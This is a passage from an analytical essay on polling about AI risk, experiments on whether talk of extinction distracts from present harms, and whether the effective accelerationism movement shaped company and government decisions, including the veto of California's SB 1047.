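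According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans in September 2026 still wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Because the 2023 and 2026 polls asked different questions, they cannot show whether support for slowing AI rose or fell, but a majority favored it both times.

British polling is similar. In an April 2026 Opinium poll for King's College London, 66% supported close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development and innovation. This is better evidence than answers to a simple question about regulation, because supporters had to accept a downside. King's College London also reported that 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed.

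Polls about extinction are especially hard to compare. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this in September 2026. Fear may have grown, but the second question is also easier to say yes to. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could call it a moderate risk and still think it unlikely.

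The second poll also came about a week after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. News like this can shift opinion for a few weeks without having a lasting effect.

Concern about present harms persisted. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public in 2023 how AI might harm people's lives, the top three answers were disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues found the same top three among researchers a year later. The public's fourth most common answer was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

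### Whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms

Even if concern about AI grew overall, talk of extinction could have drawn some of it away from bias and other present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

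In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

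Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have given present harms lower ratings than the control group did. The differences were:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
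| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences go against the distraction argument, although only the first is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and about three or four would pass the usual test by chance if none were true.

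The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check such results, and the fall did not appear again. Based on their figures, the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. Only the second study included British participants, which might explain part of the difference.

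The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since one of the two tests on impact came close to showing a distraction. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

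Reading five headlines is also very different from living through a year of coverage. By 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already heard that AI might end humanity. If hearing this had lowered their concern about bias in 2023, the experiments could not have detected it, because they had no comparison group that had never heard the idea.

A larger limitation is that participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, while institutions have to divide limited time and money. A legislative committee with time for ten hearings a year that spends three on extinction has seven left for everything else, and a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two causes. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaving open what happens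 to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments have weakened the popular version of the distraction argument, which concerns individuals, much more than the version about institutions.

### What the newspapers covered

Business already dominated AI news before the AI race. Researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford examined 760 British news articles from the first eight months of 2018 and found that nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. If products took up most of the coverage in 2023 as well, that alone would not mean they had displaced ethics and safety, which had never received most of it.

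There are fewer measurements of the coverage in 2023, and they are less detailed. Hoes and Gilardi say that alarmist coverage of AI often matches the themes of existential risk, citing a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins (2023). But an alarming headline may be about fraud, cheating in schools or lost jobs, so counting such headlines cannot show how much space went to each camp.

A useful study would sort articles from the same newspapers by subject, before and after ChatGPT's release and the two open letters. Suppose a newspaper ran 20 articles on AI in a month of 2022, 16 of them about products and four about bias. A year later it ran 200, with 160 about products, 30 about extinction and ten about bias. The number of articles on bias would have more than doubled, but their share would have fallen from 20% to 5%. Products would have stayed at 80% of the coverage, so ethics would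 have lost its share to safety rather than to commerce.

Some critics thought something like this was happening. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how discussion of existential risk reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, and how *Nature* responded with an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, The Washington Post ran a dismissive article on students' preoccupation with an AI apocalypse. Two such prominent publications would be unlikely to have run these pieces if extinction had been getting little attention. But both gave the ethics researchers' complaint a large audience, and the quarrel over the pause letter was also news.

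Ethics and safety probably each received at least as much total coverage in 2023 as in 2022, because journalists were writing so much more about AI. Ethics may well have lost part of its share, but nobody can say how much, or whether it lost that share to safety or to products, without counts of the kind described above.

### What people said and what companies did

By the summer of 2023 most Americans wanted AI to slow down, and in October most researchers wanted safety to get more priority. OpenAI still announced GPT-4 Turbo in November, and by 2025 it was reportedly giving some testers days instead of the months it had once given them. This evidence suggests that ethics and safety won the argument among the public, but that this did not slow the companies.

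People who worry about AI also use it. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of those who had tried a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. Using one is not necessarily hypocritical for a person who wants the whole industry to slow down, since giving up a useful product alone would achieve nothing. But companies earn money from what people use, so they see no difference between a worried customer and an enthusiastic one. Verdon expects the market to reward careful AI companies, which can happen only if buyers choose products for that care.

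Researchers were inconsistent in a similar way. In the AI Impacts survey, 54% said that getting an AI to do what people want, not just what they ask for, was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

Voters can also restrain companies by electing people who will regulate them, but whether they do depends on how much AI matters to them compared with prices, health care or immigration. A poll in which 72% want AI to slow down does not show how many would change their vote over it, and a politician who suspects that few would can safely leave the companies alone.

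## Whether the movement itself changed what companies and governments did

In 2023 accelerationists urged AI companies to move faster, though most Americans wanted them to slow down. The companies did speed up, but the movement caused this only if it changed the mind of somebody in charge.

### The order of events

| Date | Companies | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Nadella decides that OpenAI's technology is ready for Microsoft's products | Verdon and Bayeslord publish their founding notes |
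| October 2022 | Microsoft shrinks its ethics and society team to about seven people | – |
| December 2022 | Google declares a code red | – |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot | – |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release GPT-4, Claude and Bard | The founders explain their views in an online discussion |
| June 2023 | – | Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World" |
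| July 2023 | – | Business Insider reports that technology leaders are adding "e/acc" to their profiles |
| October 2023 | – | The Information publishes a long article on the movement, and Andreessen publishes his manifesto |
| November 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | Supporters attack OpenAI's board for firing Altman |
| December 2023 | – | Forbes names Verdon, and The New York Times profiles the movement |

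Microsoft launched its chatbot more than five months before Business Insider's article, and Google opened Bard four months before it. Even Andreessen's attack on AI "doomers", which *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) covered on 7 June, came after all the spring launches, so publicity for the movement cannot have caused them.

Someone at Microsoft or Google could still have come across e/acc earlier, but its audience was tiny. According to The Free Press, the founders' first online conversations in May 2022 drew fewer than ten listeners, and later ones drew dozens. The managers whom employees recorded gave other reasons for hurrying. Montgomery told Microsoft's ethics staff about pressure from Nadella and Scott, and Google's executives were reacting to ChatGPT.

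The industry probably also influenced the movement. The New Atlantis describes e/acc as a reaction to technologists starting to worry publicly about their own work, and cites the pause letter and the extinction statement as examples. If so, the AI race created fears that gave the movement something to oppose.

The dates are less helpful for judging later decisions. Executives at OpenAI and Meta could easily have known about e/acc by November 2023, and they almost certainly did by 2025, when OpenAI reportedly cut its testing to days. But knowing about the movement doesn't show that they followed it.

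### Supporters, sympathisers and Altman

The New Atlantis lists five prominent people who took an interest in e/acc, some of whom added the label to their profiles. None of the five ran a frontier lab. Andreessen, Tan and Jim O'Neill were investors, and Chris Prucha and Ciaran Lee had co-founded the software companies Notion and Intercom, respectively.

Andreessen came closest to having a say in a company's decision about AI. He sat on Meta's board, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in OpenAI, so he had access to people who made such decisions. But the reports on the break-up of Meta's Responsible AI team do not connect him with it, and Meta had closed another ethics team before the movement was well known.

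Altman encouraged the accelerationists without joining them. The Free Press reports that he tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me" in 2022 and said "You gotta deploy" in a December 2023 interview, but did not call himself e/acc. Between the tweet and the interview, he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI and toured the world warning politicians about the technology. The tweet reads like banter, and he had ample commercial reason to release products.

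The movement had some sympathy among Altman's staff, since an OpenAI employee, Will DePue, designed its logo. An anonymous source told The Free Press that almost all the employees who threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal had "the e/acc mindset". But one person could hardly have known the opinions of more than 700 employees, and at least one of them, Campbell, signed the letter because she was worried about safety.

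Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, as saying that effective altruists and accelerationists are "mostly the same people" and disagree only on whether it matters if humanity gets wiped out.

### How many people followed it

Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that Verdon's account had about 67,100 followers when Forbes identified him. The Free Press put the audience for the founders' regular online discussions at up to 10,000. Both audiences were sizable for a philosophy less than two years old, but they included critics and people who were just curious, and nobody kept a list of members.

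Far fewer people attended in person. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* describes a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known founders and investors, and a November 2023 club night that drew hundreds. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and had hoped to find allies, told Dodds he had found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven variants of the label.

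A small following can still matter if it includes influential people, but Hendrycks did not think effective accelerationism mattered much. He runs the Center for AI Safety and had reason to blame his opponents, yet he told Dodds that competitive pressure would decide the major events in AI and that "other ideologies, don't really matter that much".

### What Forbes changed by naming Verdon

Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos on 1 December 2023, after a forensic laboratory matched his voice to recordings of Jezos. It said that naming him was in the public interest. The next day, Pirate Wires (2023), a sympathetic technology publication, accused the Forbes reporter of exposing Verdon against his wishes and interviewing him "under extreme emotional duress".

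Readers could now see that a leading opponent of AI regulation ran an AI hardware company. Later that month, Verdon announced $14.1 million in funding for Extropic, and Tan was one of the investors. The Free Press reports that the announcement came after Verdon was identified, but investors usually agree to such sums well before they are announced, so the publicity may not have brought in the money.

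Verdon became a public spokesman for the movement. By the end of December 2023 he had appeared under his own name on Fridman's podcast, where he defended billionaires by comparing their wealth to votes (Fortune, 2023). He later joined the board of Alliance for the Future, a policy group that describes him as a founder of effective accelerationism. This gave the movement a direct connection to lobbying, which it had lacked when companies were launching their chatbots.

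### Blaming effective altruists for the OpenAI crisis

Accelerationists had an explanation for Altman's dismissal before almost anyone knew the facts. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected posts from the first weekend. Andreessen wrote "E/acc!" and shared a thread that accused "doomer people" of a "ridiculous stunt". Verdon posted that effective altruists had planned to infiltrate and take over the company, and advised founders to choose an "e/acc-friendly" board. The investor David Sacks wanted founders and investors to replace the directors and OpenAI to become an ordinary company.

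Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, but a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that the directors were worried about Altman gathering power and escaping oversight, and that existential risk had played little part in the decision. The directors' later sworn testimony agrees with this account.

The employees' threat to leave did far more to bring Altman back than these posts did. D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, so the change of directors does not look like an accelerationist purge.

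The accelerationists' version of events may have further damaged the reputation of effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried's fraud had already badly hurt. Founders choosing directors after November 2023 had a clear reason to avoid people associated with effective altruism. It is hard to tell how many did, because companies seldom announce whom they decided not to appoint. At least one of the board's critics later gained political power, when Trump chose Sacks in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

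### Whether executives began to sound like accelerationists

The movement's influence might also appear in what powerful people wrote. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) listed 19 executives and investors with control over AI, found 32 suitable texts by them and analysed 14, two each by Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pichai, the executive Mustafa Suleyman and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

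Pérez-Urbina marked each sentence that expressed or contradicted an excessive faith in technology, and each response to a concern about AI. A text's score is its points for such faith minus its points against, per 1,000 words, and stronger claims count double. For example, suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, which count double, and four that treat efficiency as the main goal, which count once. Together they add up to 16 points, or 8 per 1,000 words. If the text has no other points for such faith and has 5 points per 1,000 words against it, the final score is 3.

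Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text. Pichai, for instance, wrote in 2020 that good regulation would consider safety and fairness, and in 2025 that it should address risks "without stymying innovation". Andreessen's manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledged no concerns. In the other 13, the writer admitted a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered more technology as the answer.

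However, the evidence for a general shift after ChatGPT is weak. If each writer had been equally likely to move up or down, five or more of the seven would have moved up about 23% of the time. Only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before ChatGPT's release and one from after it. Both of Taneja's texts came before the release, and all of the other four writers' texts came after it.

Pérez-Urbina also notes that four of the five texts expressing the most quasi-religious faith in technology were recent. But ten of the 14 texts date from after ChatGPT's release, so three or four of the top five would be recent by chance alone.

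Amodei's lowest-scoring text was a speech about Anthropic's safety policy at the Bletchley summit, and the later one was an essay about how AI might improve the world, so one would expect them to differ even if his opinions had not changed. Pérez-Urbina warns against treating such differences as changes of belief and does not claim that the texts affected anyone's decisions.

The study would be a poor test of e/acc's influence even with more texts. It left out tweets and podcasts, where the movement mostly communicated, and it treats e/acc as one expression of a wider faith in technology. It suggests that technical breakthroughs, investment, rivalry with China and irritation with the safety camp caused the change. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that accelerationism is influencing AI development. It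 supports this by describing the movement's arguments and its popularity in Silicon Valley, but it does not identify a decision that the movement changed.

### Raimondo's warning and the argument about China

The American cabinet first treated the movement as something to avoid. In early December 2023 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, told a defence conference that the country could not embrace "effective acceleration" with AI because "it's too dangerous", according to The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*. The Free Press wrote that month that effective altruists dominated AI policy discussions in Washington.

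In the same appearance, Raimondo said of China's progress in AI, "We cannot let them catch up." Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) reports that she wanted more money to enforce export limits on advanced chips. She firmly opposed both e/acc and Chinese AI, and her answer to China was to restrict a market. A politician's statement that America must beat China is therefore not a sign of sympathy with accelerationists, who would rather leave markets alone.

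### The defeat of California's SB 1047

The best case for the movement's influence is SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee them. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Andreessen and Tan, the two best-known people to use the e/acc label, both fought the bill. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website that urged Californians to oppose it and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which Tan ran, lobbied against the bill and signed a letter with more than 130 start-up founders. Alliance for the Future, which had Verdon on its board, also campaigned against it. After the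 veto, the newsletter From the New World, whose writer worked for the group, stressed that a sponsor of the bill had links to effective altruist donors.

The order of events also fits. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator published a letter in June, and Pirate Wires reports that Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer sent the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, another 14 pages in early August. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, publicly opposed the bill that month. Pirate Wires attributes the change among politicians to persistent work by technology executives and policy researchers.

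But most of the bill's powerful opponents had reasons to oppose it that did not depend on e/acc. Local News Matters (2024) reports that Meta told lawmakers the bill would deter innovation, and that Google predicted California would become one of the world's worst places to develop AI. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) notes that OpenAI also opposed it. Each of these companies would have had to comply with the law, and a venture capital firm would dislike a new legal risk for its start-ups whether or not it agreed with e/acc.

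The letter that Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent in August opens with the ordinary business objections that the bill would hinder investment, create arbitrary obstacles and weaken American leadership. Another of its complaints, according to Pirate Wires, was that the bill favoured closed models over open-source ones. That is closer to Verdon's concerns, since he values open-source AI as a way to spread power. But Meta also had a commercial interest in protecting open models, and start-ups use them because they are cheap.

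Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives different reasons and does not mention effective altruism or its donors. Newsom objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous. He also worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

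Newsom may have given more respectable reasons than the ones that persuaded him. He had earlier said he worried that the bill would have a "chilling effect" on the industry, which the investors were also arguing. Andreessen and Tan therefore probably helped defeat SB 1047, but through the money, lawyers and contacts they had as investors. There would need to be a message from Newsom's office, or an account from someone who was there, to show that their philosophy also had an effect. California's later law on safety frameworks requires less than Wiener wanted, though more than an accelerationist would want.

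### Biden's order and Vance's speech in Paris

Accelerationists got much of what they wanted from Washington in early 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and replaced it with one about "removing barriers to American leadership". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Pérez-Urbina treats the two events as part of a general shift from safety to rapid action.

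People in the industry connected Trump's victory with the movement. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, referred to effective accelerationism by name after the election. But many venture capitalists were also looking forward to easier merger rules, which would raise the value of their companies. A new president also often revokes an opponent's orders.

Vance's ties to the technology industry also came from outside e/acc. The New Atlantis reports that the investor Peter Thiel and others in the New Right backed Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. The New Right is a conservative movement with roots in monarchist blogging, a background e/acc's founders did not share. The word "opportunity" could have come from any business lobby. Without drafts of the speech or testimony from its writers, it is impossible to say whether e/acc affected it.

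Accelerationists did not get everything they wanted either. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that they had seriously harmed their own cause. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a plan to stop states from regulating AI, which Andreessen Horowitz and much of the industry had wanted. According to Fortune (2025), members of both parties opposed the plan.

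### Campaign money

The industry responded the following month with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. It promised to support candidates who favoured AI and oppose those who did not. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reported that the group's founders said they would fight policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

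The group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. The technique therefore came from another industry's fight against regulation, which fits White's argument in Citation Needed that ideas like e/acc mostly make what wealthy investors already want look better.

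Before the 2026 elections, Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million, according to Blavity, while Guardrails Alliance, an opposing group, had raised about $5 million. The industry could spend far more, but Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reported in July that Democrats were running for office on AI safety and trying to halt the building of data centres.

Brockman's stake in OpenAI also makes it harder to credit the movement, because a rule that lowered the stake's value by 1% would have cost him about $300 million.

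The movement's influence would be easier to see if it had won a dispute in which business and the China hawks wanted something else. Strict accelerationists oppose limits on the chip trade, for example, but Raimondo tightened them. When accelerationists did win, large companies or investors were on the same side. Accelerationists and the industry also tried together to stop the states from regulating AI, but they lost.

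### The turn towards caution in 2026

Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, which they would have been unlikely to do if e/acc had converted them. Their support may have been partly strategic, since a slowdown can protect companies that are already ahead. Altman's support was also hard to reconcile with Brockman's spending, but OpenAI had begun to hold back some of its own models.

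Trump's language changed too. In mid-September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" which needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

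An accelerationist could accept the last remark but not the one about guardrails. Trump had not adopted the safety camp's programme either, and his softer tone did not change the law. His condition for guardrails was about China, so even at his most cautious he was closer to Raimondo's worry about falling behind than to Verdon's case for growth.
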